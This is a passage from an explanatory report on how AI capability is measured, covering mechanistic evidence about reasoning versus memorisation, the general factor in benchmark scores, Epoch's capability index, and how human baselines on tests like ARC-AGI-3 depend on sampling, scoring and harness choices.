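The sample was only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and the pattern mostly disappeared for similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning. But their evidence covers only easy mathematics, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve contaminated answers.

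Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memory from reasoning by editing OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A mechanism that serves many kinds of text should matter on average across the training data, while one that stores a single passage should matter very little. In three of the model's layers, the team removed the components of the parameters that mattered least on average. They then measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept:

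| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The parts that the team removed therefore mattered much less for reasoning than for recitation. Surprisingly, mathematics suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems or may need specialized components for exact calculation, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

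This fits reasonably well with what Ruis and colleagues found. A model could learn from many documents which steps to take and still rely on narrow, fragile components for each calculation. A single label such as "reasoning" or "memorization" would then describe only part of how it solves a word problem.

### Whether mechanism should count

People who take a functional view of intelligence think a system's internal mechanisms should not affect whether it has an ability. If it adds correctly under all the conditions that matter, it can add. Teachers judge whether pupils can add without examining their brains, and most people have also memorized the sums of single digits. If only some mechanisms counted, someone would have to choose them, and the obvious choice would be the ones people use. But it would be odd to deny that Claude can add because it doesn't carry the 1. Burnell and colleagues'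 framework takes this functional view.

Opponents reply that identical behavior can have very different causes, as in Block's example of a machine that looks up every reply. They also have a practical reason to care about mechanism, since no test covers every case a system will meet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Othello model as a case in which looking inside helped determine whether the model was exploiting superficial statistics or keeping track of the board. An internal representation of the board that researchers can read and alter is more convincing evidence that the model keeps track of it than legal moves alone.

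The solar-system model gives some support to both sides. Its nearly perfect predictions did not reveal that it had failed to learn the law of gravity, so a good score on one task was not enough to show what it had learned. But Vafa and colleagues discovered the failure by giving the model new tasks, without interpreting its activations. They chose this approach partly because the internal workings of large models are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model will behave on new data.

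How a system works internally is useful evidence of how it would perform in cases that haven't been tested. But a particular mechanism should not be an extra requirement for capability, because a system that succeeded in every relevant case would lack no ability, whatever its method.

These studies also count against Vannacci's view that token prediction explains a model's behavior well enough, since no one learned from that explanation that Claude adds numbers by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately.

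For now, evidence about mechanisms covers only a small part of what models can do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this evidence as growing for world models but sparse for linguistic understanding and for reasoning about other people's beliefs, although there is extensive behavioral evidence for both. None of the models that these researchers examined internally is close to GPT-6 Astra in ability. Finding a general mechanism for one task is also weak evidence of breadth. For example, the network with the 113-hour clock can do only one task, although its method works for every pair of numbers it can receive.

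## Is there one general capability to measure in AI systems?

A single score for general capability would be easier to justify if systems that were good at one kind of task also tended to be good at others. They need not be, since a method that solves every arithmetic problem doesn't help a model follow the plot of a film. But more than a century ago, psychologists found that people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Researchers have now found an even stronger pattern of this kind in language models, although models differ from one another for reasons that people don't.

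### The general factor in people

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between different tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explained this pattern.

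Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. If the scores on each test are standardized to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. An analyst looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between people, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Because all the correlations are equal, the best weights are also equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of that sum is (3 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4, which is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and 80% of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, no such sum could capture more than a third of the total.

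That calculation is a principal component analysis. A factor analysis of the same tests would first set aside the variance specific to each test, and the general factor would account for 70% instead of 80%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. In human samples, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

A large general factor doesn't prove that a single ability produces it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent elements could also produce one. If every test draws on a random half of thousands of elements, any two tests share about half their elements, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right.

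The general factor also describes how people differ, not how able they are. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean this pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability. Under that definition, a population of very weak models could have artificial general intelligence, so finding a general factor in AI is no evidence that any model has reached human level.

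### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They narrowed the sample to 591 because many of the models were near copies of one another. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests, which covered areas including commonsense reasoning, mathematics, history and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

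The researchers had also expected to find four narrower abilities, taken from the CHC theory of human intelligence, but the model that included them gave no sensible solution. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading, fitted the data acceptably.

Some of the difference from people comes from the tests. Models can answer hundreds of questions per test without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery also had no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed, and similar tests tend to correlate more strongly. Even so, the average of 0.73 is higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac give for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

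Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models led by Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of the DeepMind framework. The study found three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different collection.

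Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to newer benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have exaggerated how strongly the benchmarks correlate.

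### How Epoch's index works

Developers rarely test all models on the same benchmarks, because old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The paper's method of linking these scores became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

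The method adapts item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. Epoch AI treats each whole benchmark as if it were a question. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each of them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

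Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes. ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. The last row of the table applies the formula to an index value of 167.

| Index value | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 167 | 99% | 85% |

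The highest index value rose from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 147 for o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the best models need about a year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

A single number for each model summarizes the scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index by Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. That figure measures the fit to scores used to set the index, which is easier than predicting new ones. The errors also differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to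 show the opposite pattern.

The choice of index may not matter much for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers portray AI capability, replaced Epoch's index with one from the company Artificial Analysis, and the results for two of its hypotheses kept the same direction.

But Ho and colleagues built the index by assuming that capability has a single dimension, so the index can't show that it does. They say that no single number fully describes a model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity. The result also depends on which benchmarks exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

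*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out another drawback. Unlike METR's time horizon, which is expressed in human working time, Epoch's index has no outside reference. This lets the index combine many kinds of benchmark but makes its values harder to interpret. Astra's score of 167 is well above GPT-5's, but the scores don't measure how either model compares with a person.

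### Scale or a shared ability

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the correlation almost disappears. The general factor in AI could have a similar cause, because newer models have usually had more computing power (compute) and data, and their developers have worked on many skills at once.

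Kearns tested part of this explanation on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between their scores on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap, was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters, the average correlation fell to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explained some of the common variation, but most of it remained.

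Kearns nevertheless concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and larger models scored higher on it. When he included model size in the analysis, two large factors replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a third accounted for 14%.

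That evidence is weak because the second analysis also replaced a straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. Kearns ran a version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the curve split the general factor, rather than the allowance for size. The second analysis also allowed the new factors to correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the CHC hierarchy.

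However, the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale. Two models of the same size can be trained years apart and on very different amounts of data. Those differences could explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48, so Kearns's comparison doesn't show that a general factor would remain after a full adjustment for training.

Even a factor that came entirely from scale could be a real ability, because more compute might improve something that all the tasks need. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and they do so because customers want models with many skills.

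AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models improved at many language tasks just by learning to predict text. Epoch AI regards the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A fairer test would compare models from the same period that were trained with the same amount of compute and data. If those better at programming were also better at history, scale could not be the reason. Such models are hard to find because companies often keep training details secret.

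Another approach is to compare models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Ho and colleagues had enough data to do this for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. A tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.28 to 0.46 on their original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 apart. Because the recipe stayed the same within each family, separate work on each skill is unlikely to explain the gains. This is some evidence for the deep world, but the sample is small, and a combined index can rise even if a few skills don't improve.

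The most direct test would be for developers to train a model on one skill, such as programming, and measure its progress on held-out tests of unrelated skills. Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could try a version of this by checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

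### How one factor can hide a jagged profile

Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on algebra, and 2%, 4% and 6% on questions about the plot of a new film. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet an ordinary adult might score 30% on algebra and 95% on the film questions. The factor shows that the same model leads on both tests, but not which test people find easier.

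GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If all models shared that weakness, a factor analysis would not detect it, just as it does not detect an ability that all healthy adults share.

Unequal scores across benchmarks are also consistent with a single capability. In the table above, a model with an index value of 167 should score 14 points higher on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML only because the benchmarks have different slopes. Evidence of separate abilities comes from models whose ranking reverses between tasks, as Claude's and Gemini's did between software and images.

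The best models of 2026 have had very uneven abilities compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on long software tasks than on freelance projects, and GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 but did not master the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. These comparisons are imperfect because the harness limited Sol's performance and the computer tasks may be harder than ordinary office work. But together they are good evidence that tasks rank differently in difficulty for machines than for people.

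Some of the gaps have closed within months, as on ARC-AGI-3, and others more slowly, as on the freelance projects. New gaps keep appearing, partly because people look for them. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. People could therefore keep finding new failures even if the total number of weaknesses were shrinking.

Raw percentages can also make a model's profile look more even than it is. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 90% on one test and from 90% to 99% on another. The gap between its scores falls from 40 points to 9, but its odds of success on the second test rise from 9 times its odds on the first to 11 times. By that measure, the model has become slightly more uneven. To find out whether gaps really shrink, researchers would have to fix a broad list of tasks in advance, including many that weren't picked for being hard for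 AI, and test models on the same list for years.

Whether there is one general capability matters for forecasts. If Grace is right that skills reach human level at very different times, the slowest skills determine when a machine matches people at everything, and their progress is hard to infer from an average. In Epoch AI's contingent world, developers could still close the gaps, but they would have to pay for each improvement. The last gaps would probably be in tasks that few customers pay for or that are hard to check.

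### What the benchmarks measure

A strong general factor makes it harder to measure a particular ability, such as mathematics. Kearns explains that mathematics tests should correlate with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also correlate less with tests of other things, such as history, which is called discriminant validity. If every test correlates equally with every other, a high score on a mathematics test is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

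Ilić and Gignac's results show that test labels can fail these conditions badly. Scores on health questions correlated at 0.95 with scores on United States history. Two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of any pair. Both sets were short, which made their scores noisier, but correcting for the reported reliability would raise the correlation only to about 0.44.

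*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how researchers establish the construct validity of their benchmarks. It warns that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is named after can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and policies that lack good evidence. It includes a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

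In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), other researchers tried to replace the labels with ratings of what each question demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), they wrote 18 rubrics for abilities and kinds of knowledge, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social cognition and natural science. GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, based on how much that ability or knowledge contributes to success.

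For example, a word problem about a train journey might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 3 for identifying relevant information because it includes a distracting detail, and a 0 for natural science. If a model usually succeeds until the rating for identifying relevant information reaches 3, its weakness is probably in that skill rather than in arithmetic. Repeating this over thousands of questions gives a profile of the model's abilities. A separate program, called an assessor, can then use the ratings to estimate whether the model will succeed on a new question.

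These ratings have an advantage over factor analysis because they don't depend on which models are in the sample. A weakness that all models share would still show up as a demand that none of them can meet. The ratings could also show that a supposed mathematics benchmark mostly tests reading.

The drawback is that a task may place different demands on people and machines. For example, a person has to hold the nonsense words in mind, while a model can reread them. The rubrics use human concepts, and GPT-4o learned what makes a task hard largely from human text. Successful predictions on questions like the old ones would not remove this doubt, so the assessor should also predict results on new kinds of task, especially those that are easy for people and hard for models.

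## Compared with which humans, and under what conditions?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness, well below the test's human baseline of 100%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person who took the test scored 48%, which would put Astra above human level. Both human figures come from the same group of players. ARC Prize and OpenAI differ in whose results they count and how they combine them, so the score that counts as "human level" on this test depends on both choices.

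### Which people

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to cover a wide range of human ability and to learn how systems will cope with real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire at school and by adulthood. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard, the "well-educated adult". It is also less definite, because graders compare the model with a description of what such a person can do rather than with the scores of a tested group.

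METR uses skilled professionals for its timed software tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even so, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. A 50% success rate on the same mix of tasks would roughly match theirs, although it looks low.

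Some tests use an even more select group. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, describes "expert" scores from researchers who had helped create the questions. They know what each question is meant to test, so their scores are closer to the highest possible mark than to ordinary ability.

An employer who wants to replace accountants should compare a system with accountants. For a claim about general intelligence, ordinary adults are a better comparison group, since nearly everyone agrees that they have it and few of them are experts in anything. A common mistake is to change the group from one subject to the next, so that a system has to match physicists at physics and lawyers at law, which compares it with a team of experts rather than with one person.

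### Above the median at everything

Burnell and colleagues use the same sample of people for all ten of their faculties, but few of them would score above the median on every one. The share would be about 0.1% if the faculties were unrelated, and about 9% if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties.

One way to produce such correlated scores is to draw eleven random numbers for each person, one for each of the ten faculties and one shared, and subtract the shared number from the other ten. Half the variation in each score comes from the shared number, which gives the correlation of 0.5. All ten scores are above the average of zero only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, which happens for one person in eleven.

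Under the same assumptions, about half of all people would be below the 14th percentile on at least one faculty. A machine with a weakness that severe would look seriously deficient, yet its abilities could be as even as a typical person's. Only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A tester who finds a system just above the median on all ten should therefore report that about one adult in 11 could do the same.

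### How people can score both 100% and 48%

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 407 people on candidate puzzles for the second version of ARC. When that version launched, eWeek gave the human average as 60%. The table shows how many other figures can be calculated from the human tests for the second and third versions. The 42% figure comes from totalling the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

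| Test | Figure for people | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| | 75% | Success rate on each puzzle, averaged over the puzzles |
| | 66% | Successful share of all attempts |
| | 62% | The same share, including puzzles that ARC Prize later left out |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Games that at least two people finished |
| | 48% | OpenAI's estimate of the average player's score on the public games |
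| | 42% | Share of plays of the public games in which the player finished every level |

The averages differ because they give puzzles different weights. If two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten try another and five solve it, then 7 of the 12 attempts succeed, or 58%, but the average of the two puzzles' success rates is 75%.

The 100% figures come from the rule that at least two people must solve each task. About ten people tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3. If each person has a 30% chance of finishing a game, independently of the others, at least two of ten will finish it 85% of the time. A game can therefore count as solvable by humans even though most people fail it. All ten players finished the easiest public game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

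Nobody tried every game, since the average player got through about nine in a session. The 100% figure is the combined result of a large group, and machines also score higher when their results are combined. In the 2020 ARC competition, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry.

The 48% also depends on the baseline number of actions for each level. ARC Prize originally took this baseline from the second-best player, but one lucky run could set an unreasonable target. It now uses the median player among those who completed the level. On the last level of the hardest public game, only two players count, and the slower one sets the baseline. A score of 100% therefore means keeping up with typical successful players on every level, including levels that most people never reached.

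Pay and motivation affect these figures too. ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-3 players in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. It gave them one attempt at each game, prompted them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have given up long before they ran out of time. Giving up on a hard game made sense because an easy one paid the same bonus. ARC Prize excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the average. A larger bonus for hard games might have raised it further.

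Comparing the average person's 48% with Astra's 62.7% is also imperfect because people played the 25 public games and Astra played 55 hidden ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the hidden games as harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones in the official harness, which supports the paper, at least for that model. If the paper is right, the average person would probably score below 48% on the hidden games.

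OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human estimate, since it published the estimate alongside its own model's score of 38.3%. The estimate is still plausible, because people finished 42% of the plays and earned partial credit on many of the others.

### What the machine may remember

ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in what a model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model keeps any notes it writes but loses the hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra preserve that reasoning and condense older material when the conversation gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

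The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

ARC Prize favors the lower figure because it thinks that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without a developer's special features. News reports showed why a common interface is needed when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, only the second of which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

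OpenAI had already argued in July, when the official harness was discarding Sol's earlier reasoning, that the reasoning should be kept. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. On the public games, OpenAI's own settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

The higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. A human baseline for the Standard harness would need players who forgot their reasoning after every move and relied on written notes. The lower figure still suggests that Astra was much worse at choosing what to write down than at using what it remembered, which could matter in work that depends on good notes.

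Burnell and colleagues favor testing whole systems because people will use them that way, companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the model may be hard to separate from the other parts. They add that human brains also consist of specialized, connected systems.

They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues leave such problems to be settled test by test, but they want people in the human baseline to have at least the same tools as the machine.

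By that rule, the ARC-AGI-3 players are the wrong comparison for another test of Astra, in which a harness called PRO-LONG let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

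### Time, attempts and money

The time limit can determine whether an AI or a human scores higher. *PaperBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, on the task of replicating AI research papers. The people worked part-time over four weeks. Compared by hours spent, o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. The model is now old, but any test with a fixed time limit has the same problem.

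The number of attempts can also change the result. ARC Prize tested Astra once at each of six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and the headline scores are the best of the six. This makes little difference in the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%. In the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and averaged 45%, slightly below OpenAI's estimate for people. Choosing the best setting is a reasonable way to find out what Astra can do, but someone who picks a setting without testing may get a much worse result.

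Spending more can also raise a model's score. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a model had surpassed the nominal human baseline. But the public version that followed scored only 53% at its medium setting, so a claim based on the preview would not have applied to the model customers could use.

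The cost of human performance depends on what it includes. Because people finished only 42% of their plays of the public games, ARC Prize's payments come to about $35 for each finished game, not $18. That is a tenth of what Astra's 99.9% run cost per game. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a player's brain used and priced it as electricity, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as a person. The payment to players is the better guide for a buyer, who would pay for people's time or the retail price of a model.

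ARC Prize's testing policy limits a single run on the hidden games to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs it reported cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. A model tested within the limit would have had a smaller budget, though that doesn't make the Astra scores wrong.

### How reliable human baselines are

Researchers have often measured "human performance" less carefully than the phrase suggests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a study of tests of natural language understanding, concludes that the human baselines are not reliable. The people who set them earned from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. For some tests, only workers who scored at or above the median in training could take part, so the baseline left out many of the weaker ones. The researchers then used 100 questions per task and counted the majority answer of five workers as the human answer.

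If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. If that majority vote is used as "human performance", a model that scored 90% would fall below it despite doing better than every worker. With only 100 questions, chance alone could also move the human score by about five points in either direction, so a model could appear to pass or miss human level because of which questions the researchers picked.

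Better reporting would make such problems easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for the reports AI companies publish about their models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, a company that uses a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. If the company calls them experts, it should name their fields. It should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human test and the model's. A company with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

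*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggests that companies could improve their reporting considerably just by copying one another's best practices.

Good reporting can't make a small or unsuitable sample representative, but it lets readers judge what a comparison is worth. A claim of human-level performance should state:

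- who the people were, how many took part, how the testers recruited them and whether they excluded anyone
- whether the human figure is an average, a majority vote, the median of those who succeeded or the best that anyone managed
- how much time, practice, pay and help from tools the people had
- which version of the model the testers used, in which harness and with which tools and settings
- how many attempts the people and the machine had, and how the testers chose the score they reported
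- what each side cost, and what the cost includes
- whether both sides did the same tasks, and how far chance could have changed either score
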